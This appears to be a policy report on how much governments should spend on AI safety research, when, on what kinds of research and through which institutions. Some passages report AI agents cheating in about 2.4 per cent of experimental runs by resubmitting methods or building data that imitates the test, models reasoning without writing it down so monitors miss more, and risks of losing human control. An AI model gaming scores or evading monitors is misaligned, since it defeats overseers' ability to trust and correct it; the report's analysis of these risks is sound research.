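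Advocates who start from economic models ask for far more. The forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* puts world spending in 2024 at just over $100 million and infers from Jones's model that the United States alone should spend 3,000 to 15,000 times as much, or $300 billion to $1.5 trillion a year. An error in units inflates Jones's results, and therefore this estimate too.

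The table puts the main sums on a yearly basis. Apart from the first row, they are for the United States.

| Basis | Dollars a year | What the sum represents |
|---|---|---|
| Published government budgets, all countries | $130 million to $250 million | Present plans and appropriations |
| Obernolte's withdrawn proposal | $100 million | One federal office |
| New Lines Institute | $300 million | One kind of research |
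| Nuclear, aviation and epidemic budgets | $0.9 billion to $2.8 billion each | Mostly regulation and supplies |
| A third of federal non-defence AI research | $1.1 billion | A share of existing spending |
| $10 billion programme, spread over five years | $2 billion | Worth paying if it prevents enough harm |
| A third of leading companies' research | About $17 billion | Private money, based on a round figure |
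| Growth model, takeover unlikely | $27 billion | The most people would pay for complete safety |
| Jones's "easy to justify" figure | $100 billion | A judgement informed by a model |
| Asteroid spending scaled to a 1% risk | $125 billion | Equal spending per unit of risk |
| Growth model, 10% risk at takeover | $16.5 trillion | The most people would pay for complete safety |

Much of the gap arises because some rows are prices and others are upper limits on what would be worth paying. A family might pay $5,000 to be certain that its house will never burn down, but that doesn't mean it should spend $5,000 on smoke alarms. The growth model estimates a limit like the $5,000, while New Lines Institute proposes paying for one kind of safety measure. To get from such a limit to a budget, a government would have to know how much safety each extra dollar buys, and none of these methods provides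 that.

Most of the remaining gap comes from the probability of disaster. The two growth-model rows use the same economy and the same preferences, but in the last row the chance of disaster is a thousand times higher and the payment is about 600 times larger. The methods that give $1 billion to $3 billion agree more closely because they leave that probability out. Evidence that AI was ten times as dangerous as people had thought would not change the nuclear regulator's budget or the amount equal to a third of federal AI research.

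## How does the expected date of harm change how much to spend, and when?

In Jones's model, the United States should spend 16.9 per cent of GDP a year on preventing extinction from AI if the danger comes in five years, 15.8 per cent if it comes in ten, and 10.2 per cent if it comes in twenty. The yearly budget is higher when the date is nearer, but the total is smaller because there are fewer years to spend in. The model does not include the time that research takes. If it did, a nearer date would make quick research more urgent and slow research less valuable, because research finished after the harm cannot prevent it.

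### Five, ten or twenty years

The table adds up Jones's yearly figures and shows how much risk remains after the spending. The risk starts at 1 per cent in every row.

| Years until the danger | Share of GDP a year | Total, in years of GDP | Extinction risk left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.9% | 0.85 | 0.78% |
| 10 | 15.8% | 1.58 | 0.67% |
| 20 | 10.2% | 2.04 | 0.62% |

If harm is expected in five years instead of ten, the yearly rate of spending barely rises. Each further cut in consumption hurts more than the last, so people would rather accept some extra risk than fit ten years of spending into five.

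Much of the drop at twenty years comes from Jones's adjustment for age, which leaves someone who is 40 today with only twenty years of life to lose by then. Without that adjustment, the same formula gives about 14.5 per cent of GDP a year instead of 10.2. A government has little reason to make the adjustment, since there will still be many 40-year-olds in twenty years.

These percentages also contain the mismatch of units described earlier, and correcting it reduces all three to zero at a 1 per cent risk. At a 10 per cent risk, the corrected formula gives about 28 per cent of GDP a year for a danger five years away, 16 per cent for ten years and 6 per cent for twenty. The yearly rate still rises as the date gets closer, and more steeply than in the original. But the total no longer falls steadily, as it is about 1.4 times annual GDP for five years, 1.6 for ten and 1.2 for twenty.

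The model assumes that the risk is the same size whenever the danger comes, which limits what it can show about dates. LEAP's experts thought mass death by 2050 would be five times as likely with rapid progress as with slow progress. A minister who comes to expect AI sooner may therefore also have to raise the estimate of the risk, and in the model the size of the risk matters more than the date.

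The other assumption is that spending takes effect immediately, so a dollar spent in the final year reduces the risk as much as a dollar spent in the first. If spending took eight years to have an effect, only the first two years of spending would help against a danger ten years away.

### Adding the research lag

A simple formula shows what the lag does. Let *F*(*t*) be the harm timeline, the probability that the harm has happened by year *t*. Suppose a project takes *L* years to produce results, which then remove a fraction *r* of the risk that is still to come. The project averts

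*r* × (*F*(end) − *F*(*L*))

where "end" is the last year that the planner cares about. The term in brackets is the chance that the harm comes after the results do, and *r* is the share of it that the research removes. Nothing the project finds can affect *F*(*L*), the risk that comes first.

The next table gives two invented timelines for a disaster that would cost $1 trillion. The chance of disaster within thirty years is 10 per cent on both, but most of that risk comes in the first five years on the early timeline and after the tenth year on the late one.

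| Chance of disaster by | Year 2 | Year 5 | Year 10 | Year 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early curve | 2% | 6% | 8% | 10% |
| Late curve | 0.2% | 1% | 2% | 10% |

Suppose a project removes a tenth of the risk that remains once its results arrive. If the results take two years, the project averts 0.1 × (10 − 2), or 0.8 percentage points, of risk on the early curve. If a disaster would cost $1 trillion, that reduction is worth $8 billion.

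| | Results after 2 years | Results after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Early curve | 0.8 points, $8 billion | 0.2 points, $2 billion |
| Late curve | 0.98 points, $9.8 billion | 0.8 points, $8 billion |

The quick project is worth roughly the same on both curves, but the slow one is worth four times as much on the late curve as on the early one. A government that could fund the slow project for $5 billion should therefore do so only if it believes the late curve. If all the risk came within nine years, the slow project would be worth nothing, however good its results.

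Neither project is worth more when the danger is closer. If the total risk stays the same, moving the danger earlier only means that some of the risk comes before the project can reduce it. However, delaying the project loses more of its value when the danger is early.

The formula leaves out some useful results that research produces before it is finished, and the possibility that its effect may fade as AI systems change. It also leaves out that people who escape the disaster in one year remain exposed in later years, which lowers the benefit slightly. If the research cuts the risk in each later year by a tenth, the quick project averts 0.77 points on the early curve instead of 0.8.

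The lag matters for real forecasts too. LEAP's experts placed half of the risk of a smaller disaster by 2050 in the period between 2035 and 2050, so research that finishes in 2035 could still help considerably. But a planner who shares the safety leaders' expectation of AGI around 2033, and thinks the worst dangers would follow soon after, should be much more doubtful about an eight-year project.

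### What a government loses by waiting

If a government postpones the quick project by three years, the results arrive in year five. The benefit then falls from 0.8 to 0.4 points on the early curve, but only from 0.98 to 0.9 on the late one. To be worthwhile, the delay must therefore make the research twice as effective on the early curve, but only 9 per cent more effective on the late one.

The required improvement of 9 per cent in three years seems achievable. Researchers who can study a dangerous kind of system are likely to choose better questions than researchers who have to imagine it. A safety team that received a grant in 2016 could not have tested a chatbot like today's, because nobody had built one. Money saved now also earns interest, and a richer society can afford to spend more on safety later. Gan points out that in some economic growth models the best plan shifts resources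 towards safety as people get richer.

AI may also make the research cheaper and faster. If the ten-year project would take only four years with the AI systems available three years from now, a government that waited for them would have its results in year seven. A government that started today and never used the new systems would have its results in year ten.

But a team that starts today can also use the AI tools. By year three it has done three years of work, and at the new speed the remaining seven years of work take 2.8 years, so it finishes in year 5.8. On the early curve, finishing 1.2 years sooner averts about another 0.05 points, worth roughly $0.5 billion. Starting now is better unless the first three years of work cost at least that much more than the same work would later cost with AI.

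Another problem with relying on automated research is that an AI system that can do the work of a good safety researcher can probably do the work of a good capability researcher too, so the cheap research and the danger may arrive together. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) doubts that companies are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI speeding up the research, and calls their plans for doing so "nebulous". Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*.

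Training researchers and building institutes take years, whatever the budget. A doctoral student who starts in 2027 will probably not finish before 2030, and a new institute needs time to hire people and learn which projects are worth funding. A government that waits until the danger is obvious may have plenty of money but too few researchers to fund.

Nobody knows which curve is right, so we should compare the two possible mistakes. Suppose waiting three years would make the quick project 20% more effective.

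| | Fund now | Wait three years | Effect of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early curve | 0.80 points | 0.48 points | Loses 0.32 |
| Late curve | 0.98 points | 1.08 points | Gains 0.10 |

The government should wait only if it thinks the late curve is more than 76 per cent likely to be right. If it puts that probability at 50 per cent, it should fund the project now, even though there is an even chance that waiting will turn out to have been better.

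This result holds only if later spending cannot make up for a late start. If an emergency programme could get the same results in one year instead of two, a government could wait a year without losing progress and use the time to find out which curve it was on. The government would also need a warning to start the programme in time, and the American security practitioners surveyed in 2026 split evenly on whether reliable warning signs would come before AGI. The case for spending early is therefore strongest for training and institutions, which are slow to build and useful on either curve. It is weaker for equipment such as computing power, which a government can buy quickly and perhaps more cheaply later.

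### A model of one lab's choice

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, applies the timing question to a company's computing power. The model describes a lab whose AI has just learned to automate coding. At full speed, the lab needs 18 months to build a system that outperforms top experts. It gives 50 per cent of its computing power to capability research, 5 per cent to safety research and 45 per cent to customers, and its total computing power doubles every six months.

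The danger in the model is a permanent loss of human control. Its probability in a given month is roughly

(*h* + *ku*) · exp(−*S*)

Here *h* is the danger of using models at the current level of ability for a month, *u* is the speed of progress, and *k* is the danger of each step up in ability, which is the same however fast the lab takes it. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces every later danger by the same proportion. Half of the lab's safety learning happens anyway, for instance from watching its models in use. The other half grows with the square root of safety research's share of computing power, so quadrupling that share doubles this part of the learning.

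At full speed, the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. Gan then lets a regulator move computing power from customers to safety research, as long as customers lose no more than about two months' worth of the services they would have received during the 18 months. The table shows the results of three ways to use this allowance, none of which delays the lab's progress.

| Plan | Safety's share of computing power | Chance of catastrophe |
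|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 5% throughout | 75% |
| Constant | 14.8% throughout | 57.7% |
| One change | 25.8% early on, then 5% | 52.1% |
| Many changes | Over a third at the start, falling to 5% halfway through the gain in ability | 51.0% |

Customers lose the same amount under the last three plans, so only timing explains the difference between 57.7 and 51 per cent. Knowledge protects people from the month it is gained until the end of the period, so earlier knowledge protects them for longer. As in the lag formula, the value of a result depends on how much risk is still to come. In the model, customers also lose less when they give up computing power to safety work early, because the lab's AI models are weaker then.

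In the model, the lab might do better to wait if safety research becomes more productive as AI improves. Gan finds that productivity would have to rise more than 3.16-fold over the period to reverse the advice to put safety first, and even that might not be enough.

These results depend on figures that Gan did not estimate. The starting risk of 75 per cent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. The fall from 25 to 14 per cent mentioned earlier comes from the same model with a lower starting risk. In both cases, the total hazard falls by about half. The size of that fall depends on another judgement in the AI Futures Project's example, which Gan interprets to mean that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk from 75 to 40 per cent. Gan sets the productivity of safety research to fit that judgement. If a year of safety work would achieve much less, the reallocation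 would also achieve much less.

The model also assumes that safety learning depends on the share of the lab's computing power devoted to safety, not the amount. The lab learns as much from using a third of its chips in the first month as in the eighteenth, when it has eight times as many. This may overstate the value of early work. Gan shows that if part of the learning grows with the lab's total computing power, one reason for working early can disappear, though early work still protects people for longer. The baseline also assumes that the danger ends after 18 months.

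Public grants could do more before an 18-month emergency than during one, since a slow grant programme could spend much of that time choosing whom to fund. In Gan's model, safety knowledge starts at zero, but earlier research could raise that starting point. If that research had already halved the hazard, the chance of catastrophe at full speed would be 50 per cent instead of 75, about as good as under the best plan in the table, without customers giving up anything.

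### Buying time instead

A government can also make research more useful by delaying the danger. Suppose a project takes five years and removes a tenth of the risk that remains when it finishes. On the early curve, 4 percentage points remain by then, so the project averts 0.4 points. If a policy moves the whole curve three years later, 8 points remain and the project averts 0.8, the same gain as doubling its effectiveness without the delay.

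Without useful research, though, the delay only postpones both the disaster and AI's benefits. The extra years of life and income have some value, but the chance that the disaster eventually happens stays the same.

In Gan's model, slowing capability research can add to the risk of catastrophe because people spend more months using models that are already dangerous. At the baseline productivity of safety research, what researchers learn in the extra time easily outweighs this added risk. If safety research were less than about 16 per cent as productive as that baseline, slowing capability research would by itself make catastrophe more likely. Delay is therefore at least as much a complement to research funding as a substitute for it.

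On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that the company would use the time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He may extend the delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory, according to Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

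Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, six weeks without pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which the group thinks is a slight underestimate. Anthropic's other research continues during those weeks.

Amodei, by contrast, calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted by StanislavKrym, 2026, in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Both could be right, since Amodei is describing what the company gives up and Lifland what the world gains. The two-to-three-day figure also leaves out the delay's main purpose, which is to make one particular model safer and harder to steal. One commenter on the passage asked whether Anthropic had merely reached a natural break between training runs, which outsiders can't easily check.

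Waiting periods would have a larger effect. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law requiring a company to wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) also used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much a waiting period would delay superintelligence ("ASI").

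| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay in one company's pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |

A waiting period can delay the milestone by more than its length because it applies to one model after another. Gould and Bostock explain that the effect is still modest because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the one being held back. All five estimates come from one group's forecasting model, and Lifland says the figures for the longer wait are highly uncertain.

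The lag formula gives a rough dollar value for these delays. Between years two and five of the early curve, the chance of the $1 trillion disaster rises by 1.3 points a year. For the five-year project that removes a tenth of the later risk, each day of delay is worth about $3.7 million, so three days would be worth $11 million and 126 days about $460 million. If a whole field's research removed half of the later risk, the same delays would be worth five times as much.

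Those sums are comparable with the budgets that governments are considering, so a finance ministry should treat regulation and research as related. A waiting period costs the public budget very little. The burden falls on companies and on customers, who wait longer for better models, and it would not appear in any table of AI safety spending.

People who want to slow AI down disagree about how much time is needed. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) argued for slower progress so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Gould and Bostock quote its claim that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger, and reply that the proposed waiting periods would not provide that much time. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years.

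A single country probably can't gain that much time. Amodei says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and he rejects a full pause partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, use the time to negotiate a slowdown with China, and resume only if the talks failed. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

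Such an agreement would change which research is worth funding. If it held, a ten-year project that began in 2027 would finish three years before superintelligence arrived. Without it, if superintelligence is only a few years away, as some people expect, the same project would finish too late to affect how developers built the first such system. A government that doubts an agreement is possible should put more of its money into work that produces results within two or three years, while one that is seriously negotiating has reason to start the slow projects now.

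## Which research should be funded, and how much more money can the field use?

A government that expects severe harm within about five years would gain most from funding independent evaluation and defences against cyber and biological attack, because some of this work produces results quickly and companies fund only part of it. If it expects the harm later, it should put more into alignment theory and formal guarantees, which companies rarely fund. Applications to one British programme suggest that the field could use another $25 million to $70 million almost immediately. To use billions, the field would need years of growth, or AI systems that can do much of the research.

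### What each kind of research would deliver

The table orders the main candidates by research lag. The lag for monitoring, 6 to 18 months, is the horizon Anthropic's interpretability team has set itself. The other lags are rough judgements, because nobody has measured them.

| Research | What it would deliver | Rough lag | Would companies pay anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Safeguards that are harder to get round | 6 to 18 months | Mostly |
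| Interpretability for monitoring | Warnings based on a model's internal activity | 6 to 18 months | Mostly |
| Evaluation science | Accurate tests of danger, and comparisons between rival models | 1 to 2 years | For their own models |
| Cyber defence | Software with fewer flaws | 1 to 3 years | Partly |
| Biological defence | Earlier detection of outbreaks, then faster vaccines | 2 to 10 years | Little, apart from credits |
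| Alignment theory | Reasons to expect a system to stay safe in new situations | 3 to 10 years or more | Rarely |
| Full interpretability | A complete account of how a model works | 5 to 10 years or more | Less than before |
| Formal guarantees | Proof that an AI system stays within stated limits | 5 to 15 years | Rarely |

Robustness is the easiest area to leave to companies, since a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards) is bad publicity for whoever sells the model. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company set a goal in February 2026 to find jailbreaks in its filters against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it rewards for finding them. It met the goal in October, almost three months early, with an automated system. A public grant for the same work would probably have replaced the company's own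 money.

Companies test their own models too, but they have little reason to publish fair comparisons with their rivals. The AI Security Institute compared models' cyber skills and found that two recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, perform about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. Even if a company protects its own model well, an attacker may be able to download one with similar skills about half a year later and remove its safeguards. Defences that work regardless of which model the attacker uses will stay useful for longer than one company's safeguards.

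Companies pay for some of those defences. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* lists a service that looks for vulnerabilities in open-source software. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. It had earlier taken experts 20 person-years to prove the core of one operating system correct.

Formal guarantees for AI systems are much harder to produce. Researchers can prove that a program will never crash with a memory error because they agree on exactly what a memory error is, but have no equally exact definition of deceiving a user. Britain's ARIA pays for work on such guarantees, and its *Funded projects* include teams in formal verification and in category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics.

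Alignment theory usually aims for weaker results than a proof about a finished product. Resolution, the new nonprofit that Coefficient Giving is funding, is looking for what it calls asymptotic guarantees, which would show that a training method reduces the chance of unsafe behaviour to a tolerable level if training runs long enough and uses enough data. Mathematicians have proved such results for some simpler learning algorithms but not for neural networks. Resolution plans to prove them under simplifying assumptions, then move real training as close to those assumptions as possible. Even if that works, the theorem will not exactly describe the system people use.

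Some people doubt that any realistic programme could succeed. In an August 2026 debate, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn about superintelligence, argued that aligning it is more or less beyond current institutions (gustaf, *Transcript*, 2026). Geoffrey Irving, Resolution's chief scientist, strongly disagreed. If Yudkowsky is right, a bigger theory budget would achieve little without a long delay in AI development.

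### Short projects and long ones

In interpretability, expected timelines for severe AI risks have changed what researchers work on. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team used to aim mainly to fully understand how neural networks work, but over the past year has moved towards research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

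One reason is that models are getting better at solving problems without writing down their reasoning, so people who monitor the written reasoning may miss more. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. The team also has more incidents to investigate, including cyberattacks by AI systems on real targets, and needs to find out what was happening inside the model when it acted. Lindsey adds that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and that the new monitoring tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

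Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change by December 2025, as Smith and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Two leading companies are now doing less of the long-term work, so public money could fill the gap. But these teams know the subject well, so their decisions are also some evidence that the work is a poor investment.

Resolution also thinks superintelligence may arrive within a few years, but it has chosen to pursue theoretical research. It expects AI to speed up the mathematics and theory to help researchers discard false results that experiments alone might not expose. The two groups could therefore agree about dates and still choose different projects, because they disagree about how much automation can shorten the time theoretical research takes to become useful.

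The previous section's invented harm timelines show how much this matters. Most of the risk falls in the first five years on the early curve and after year ten on the late one. Suppose a budget spent entirely on short projects would remove a tenth of the risk remaining after two years, while the same budget spent entirely on long projects would remove three-tenths of the risk remaining after ten years. Suppose also that half the money achieves 71 per cent as much as all of it, because funders choose the best projects first. The table shows how many percentage points of risk each plan would avert.

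| Plan | Early curve | Late curve |
|---|---|---|
| All short projects | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| All long projects | 0.60 | 2.40 |
| Half of each | 0.96 | 2.27 |

The mixed plan is best on the early curve and close to best on the late one, which is a good reason to fund both kinds of project when nobody knows the date. If automation cut the long projects' lag from ten years to three, they would avert 2 points on the early curve instead of 0.6, and Resolution's bet would look much better.

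The result depends on how quickly returns fall. If half the money achieved only half as much, the mixed plan would avert 0.69 points on the early curve and 1.63 on the late one. A funder who thought the two curves equally likely would then do best to fund only long projects.

The comparison also depends on how much of the short work companies would do anyway. If they would have done four-fifths of it, a public budget spent on it would avert only 0.16 points on the early curve, compared with 0.6 from long projects. A short timeline alone is therefore a weak reason for a government to fund robustness or monitoring, but a better reason to fund short projects that companies neglect, such as independent tests of their models.

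### Does money follow expert concern?

Britain's recent package addresses some of the five risks that the Delphi experts rated most severe, with money for AISI and for biological and cyber defence. The package includes no comparable research programme on two of the others, competitive dynamics and power centralisation.

That may be reasonable. MIT suggests that guardrails on AI models may not solve such problems, and that competition policy or international agreements may also be needed. One panellist thought power centralisation would be hard to reverse "through technical interventions alone". Research can still help with competitive dynamics, for instance by finding ways to verify that a rival country is keeping an agreement. The ranking is a poor guide to dividing a budget, because the experts judged how severe each risk is, not how much an extra million pounds would reduce it.

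The best breakdown of American grants by topic covers only 2018 to 2022. FAS estimated each topic's share from a random sample of 500 grants that the NSF's computing directorate awarded in those years, which it sorted by title and abstract. If those shares held across the NSF's AI research budget of nearly $800 million a year, robustness received about $48 million a year (6 per cent), and interpretability and fairness received about $16 million each (2 per cent). Programmes dedicated to trustworthy AI received only about $20 million a year, so most of the relevant money went through general programmes.

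These shares are imprecise. The sample had only 100 grants a year, and some had nothing to do with AI, so an estimate of 2 per cent may be based on one or two grants a year. FAS found no clear trend for robustness, interpretability or fairness. Research on privacy rose from under 1 per cent in 2018 to over 6 per cent in 2022, but FAS could not identify why. All of these grants predate ChatGPT, so the figures are weak evidence of what the NSF funds today.

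AISI's Alignment Project is more recent evidence of public priorities, though it has many private partners and covers only alignment. Its first round put £27 million into research in fields from learning theory to economics.

### How much more the field could use now

The same round offers the most direct evidence of how much more money the field can use. The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals and funded 60 of them, at an average of £450,000 each. The Alignment Project offers up to £1 million per grant.

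AISI gave no count of good proposals that it had to turn down, but the figures allow some estimates:

| Extra proposals funded, at £450,000 each | Extra cost |
|---|---|
| The other 41 on the shortlist | £18 million |
| Those 41, and one in ten of the 700 that missed the shortlist | £50 million |
| Every rejected proposal | Over £330 million |

The first row is plausible because those proposals had passed an assessment of their feasibility, relevance and team. The second row relies on a guess, and the third is an upper limit that no sensible funder would approach. In dollars, the first two rows come to about $25 million and $70 million. A second round might attract fewer good ideas, since the first may have included projects researchers had been waiting to propose. It might also attract more, if researchers in other fields have since learned about the funding.

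The field needs people to lead the work as well as good proposals. Resolution says a shortage of experienced researchers to found new organisations is one reason the available money is hard to spend. It aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. With that many staff, spending the unconditional $108 million of its grant over three years would come to $450,000 to $900,000 per employee per year, including computing and a small budget for grants to others.

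The terms of the grant also suggest that people are scarcer than money. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that the remaining $52 million depends on successful hiring and on how much computing the organisation needs. The donor confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation, far less time than it takes to train a researcher.

Resolution pays well above nonprofit and academic norms, though it doesn't match the equity that frontier companies offer. Higher pay enlarges the field when it attracts a physicist or someone who would otherwise make models more capable. It enlarges the field much less when one safety organisation hires from another. Irving and two other members of Resolution's founding team came from AISI, so a donor's grant has moved researchers out of the main public institute. They may well achieve more in their new jobs, but it would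 be wrong to count the whole grant as additional research.

Suppose $10 million pays for 20 researchers, but 15 of them already worked on AI safety elsewhere. Unless those 15 researchers' former employers can replace them, the field has gained five people at $2 million each. Resolution concedes that its hiring may worsen the shortage. It also fears that it will harm opportunities for people early in their careers, because it wants experienced staff and doesn't plan to train beginners who need a lot of supervision. A government could ease the shortage, though only slowly, by funding doctoral and postdoctoral places.

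The field can spend money faster on computing than on hiring. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for research on open-weight models, and a team can start using credits within days. Resolution hopes to raise at least ten times its initial target of $100 million to $150 million if it can show that automated research works. A single organisation might then be able to spend more than $1 billion, presumably most of it on computing.

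Without that, growth would have to be gradual. Governments and donors now spend between $200 million and $450 million a year. If the field could double its spending every year without much waste, it would reach $1 billion a year in one to two and a half years, and $3 billion in three to four. A finance ministry that accepts either $1 billion or $3 billion as the right annual budget should commit to a schedule of annual increases instead of spending the full amount in the first year.

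### Can AI do the research?

In early 2026, Anthropic tested automated research on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weaker model trains a stronger one. This problem stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. A score of 0 means that the stronger model did no better than the weaker one, and 1 means that the stronger model reached its full ability. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that two of the company's researchers reached 0.23 after seven days, and that nine Claude agents then reached 0.97 in another five days for about $18,000.

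That success only partly carried over to other tasks. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported that the agents' best method scored 0.94 on mathematics but only 0.47 on coding. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the gains then vanished in production.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a later, broader experiment on ten faults that public tests already measure, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. For each fault, five agents read earlier research, proposed training methods and tried them on a small model for about half an hour at a time. They could see one another's results and build on them. The improvements mostly held up when the researchers checked the best methods on a test the agents had never seen, in simulated conversations, and on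 models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues also gave 28 safety researchers up to eight hours each to propose ideas. The researchers proposed ideas for seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. More surprisingly, agents did no better when they started from a human idea.

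The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, and the people cost $150 an hour. Running five agents for the full 48 hours would therefore cost about $960, less than the $1,200 for one person's eight hours. Neither figure includes the cost of the chips used for training or of building the tests.

Cheap agents may not make up for the shortage of people, because these experiments used problems that a computer can score, and Anthropic notes that most alignment research is not like that. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, who worked at AISI at the time, argue that automated research could convince people that a dangerous system is safe even if the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone.

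They argue that developers can't safely test a powerful system by giving it the chance to do serious harm, so researchers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests, and judge how much it reveals. Human judgement on such questions has systematic flaws. If developers train agents to produce research that human reviewers approve of, the remaining errors will tend to be ones the reviewers don't notice. Agents may also make mistakes that no human would make, and that reviewers therefore don't look for.

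Combining the evidence is also hard. Suppose ten tests each have a 20 per cent chance of missing a dangerous model. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million. If all ten share the same flaw, the chance is still 20 per cent. Agents built on one model share training data and tendencies, so a thousand of their studies might provide much less reassurance than a thousand independent ones.

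Human research has some of these problems too. In most sciences, later experiments expose earlier mistakes, but AI safety researchers might discover a mistake only after a company has released a dangerous system. Bowkis and colleagues point out that capability research is easier to check, because a benchmark soon shows whether a change worked. Automation could therefore speed up capability research more than safety research.

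Agents need supervision even on well-measured problems. Chen and colleagues found cheating in about 38 of 1,601 runs (2.4 per cent) and excluded those runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, and others built training data that imitated the test. The monitors may have missed other cases.

Automation therefore loosens the limit mainly for research that can be scored reliably. Cotton-Barratt (2026) argues in *Three types of automated alignment work* that this makes better measures more valuable, because agents could soon do a lot of experimental work towards whatever target people set. If the target is badly chosen, they may improve the score while making the system worse. Chen and colleagues found that training against a single benchmark did not produce improvements that generalised. A government that wants to use automated research should first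 pay people to design good tests and review the results, then buy more computing as those tests prove reliable.

### When safety research makes models more capable

One of AISI's 60 grants went to a Stanford project on making AI training more predictable, so that developers could steer models towards safer behaviour. The project will also test whether a change to the model's design speeds up training and improves performance. AI companies would want that result even if they had no interest in safety.

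Automated research raises the same worry on a larger scale. Cotton-Barratt argues that an AI system needs much the same abilities to run alignment experiments as capability experiments, so speeding up that kind of automation is not a priority. Conceptual research, which includes deciding what to measure, is harder to automate, but Cotton-Barratt thinks helping to automate it would probably do more good, despite some danger.

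One reply is that the spillover is small compared with what companies already spend. If a $1 billion safety programme did as much for capability research as $100 million of direct spending, it would add 0.2 per cent to a capability research budget of $50 billion. That is reassuring for typical projects, but an unusually good idea can be worth far more to capability research than it cost, as was training on human preferences, which Irving helped to establish as an alignment method.

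Funders can also check for spillovers directly. Chen and colleagues tested models on general knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following so they could reject any method that made a model less capable. A funder could use the same tests to find out whether a safety project had made a model unexpectedly more capable and, if so, review the result before publication. Resolution plans to publish openly by default, but only after checking for dangerous uses. In cyber defence, Thinking Machines suggests training models in skills that may help defenders more than attackers, such as detecting attacks, and measuring whether the models' offensive skills also improve.

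A related complaint is that organisations stretch the word "safety" to cover ordinary product work. In the NSF sample, FAS put trustworthy AI at 10 to 15 per cent of the money in most years when it counted only each grant's main focus, and at about 18 per cent when it included grants with a partial focus. An agency under pressure to report more safety research could raise its figure by several points by changing which grants it counts, without funding anything new.

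The boundary is no clearer inside companies. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* describes a team that studies how AI affects people's well-being and relationships, and uses the findings to improve the company's products. The company is open about both aims, so it isn't mislabelling the work, but two honest auditors could still disagree about how much of the team's budget to count as safety research. It is more useful for a public funder to ask whether the company would do the work without a grant, since even genuine safety research may not need one.

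## Through which institutions should the money be spent?

A government that expects severe harm within a few years should put most of its extra money through bodies that already exist. A new programme can take more than a year to start its first project, and one that needs a new law takes longer. A government that expects the harm later has time to build something better. The table gives rough judgements on everything except speed, because speed depends more on whether the body already exists than on the type of instrument.

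| Instrument | Expertise | Independence from AI companies | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute | High, if it can keep its staff | Limited, since companies control access to their models | To ministers and the legislature |
| Programme-manager agency | Depends on the director | Fairly high, unless companies advise it | Weak from day to day |
| Open grants | High, through reviewers | High | Clear rules, slow checks |
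| Prizes | Comes from the entrants | High, if the test is fair | Strong where a test decides the winner |
| Shared computing | Comes from the users | High, if the state owns the machines | Clear for costs, less so for results |
| Joint fund | High | Lowest | Blurred, because several funders share it |

### A government institute

AISI has its own researchers, so it can begin testing a model as soon as a company provides it. In late 2024, AISI and its American counterpart tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. Most academics could use the models only after release, much as any customer would.

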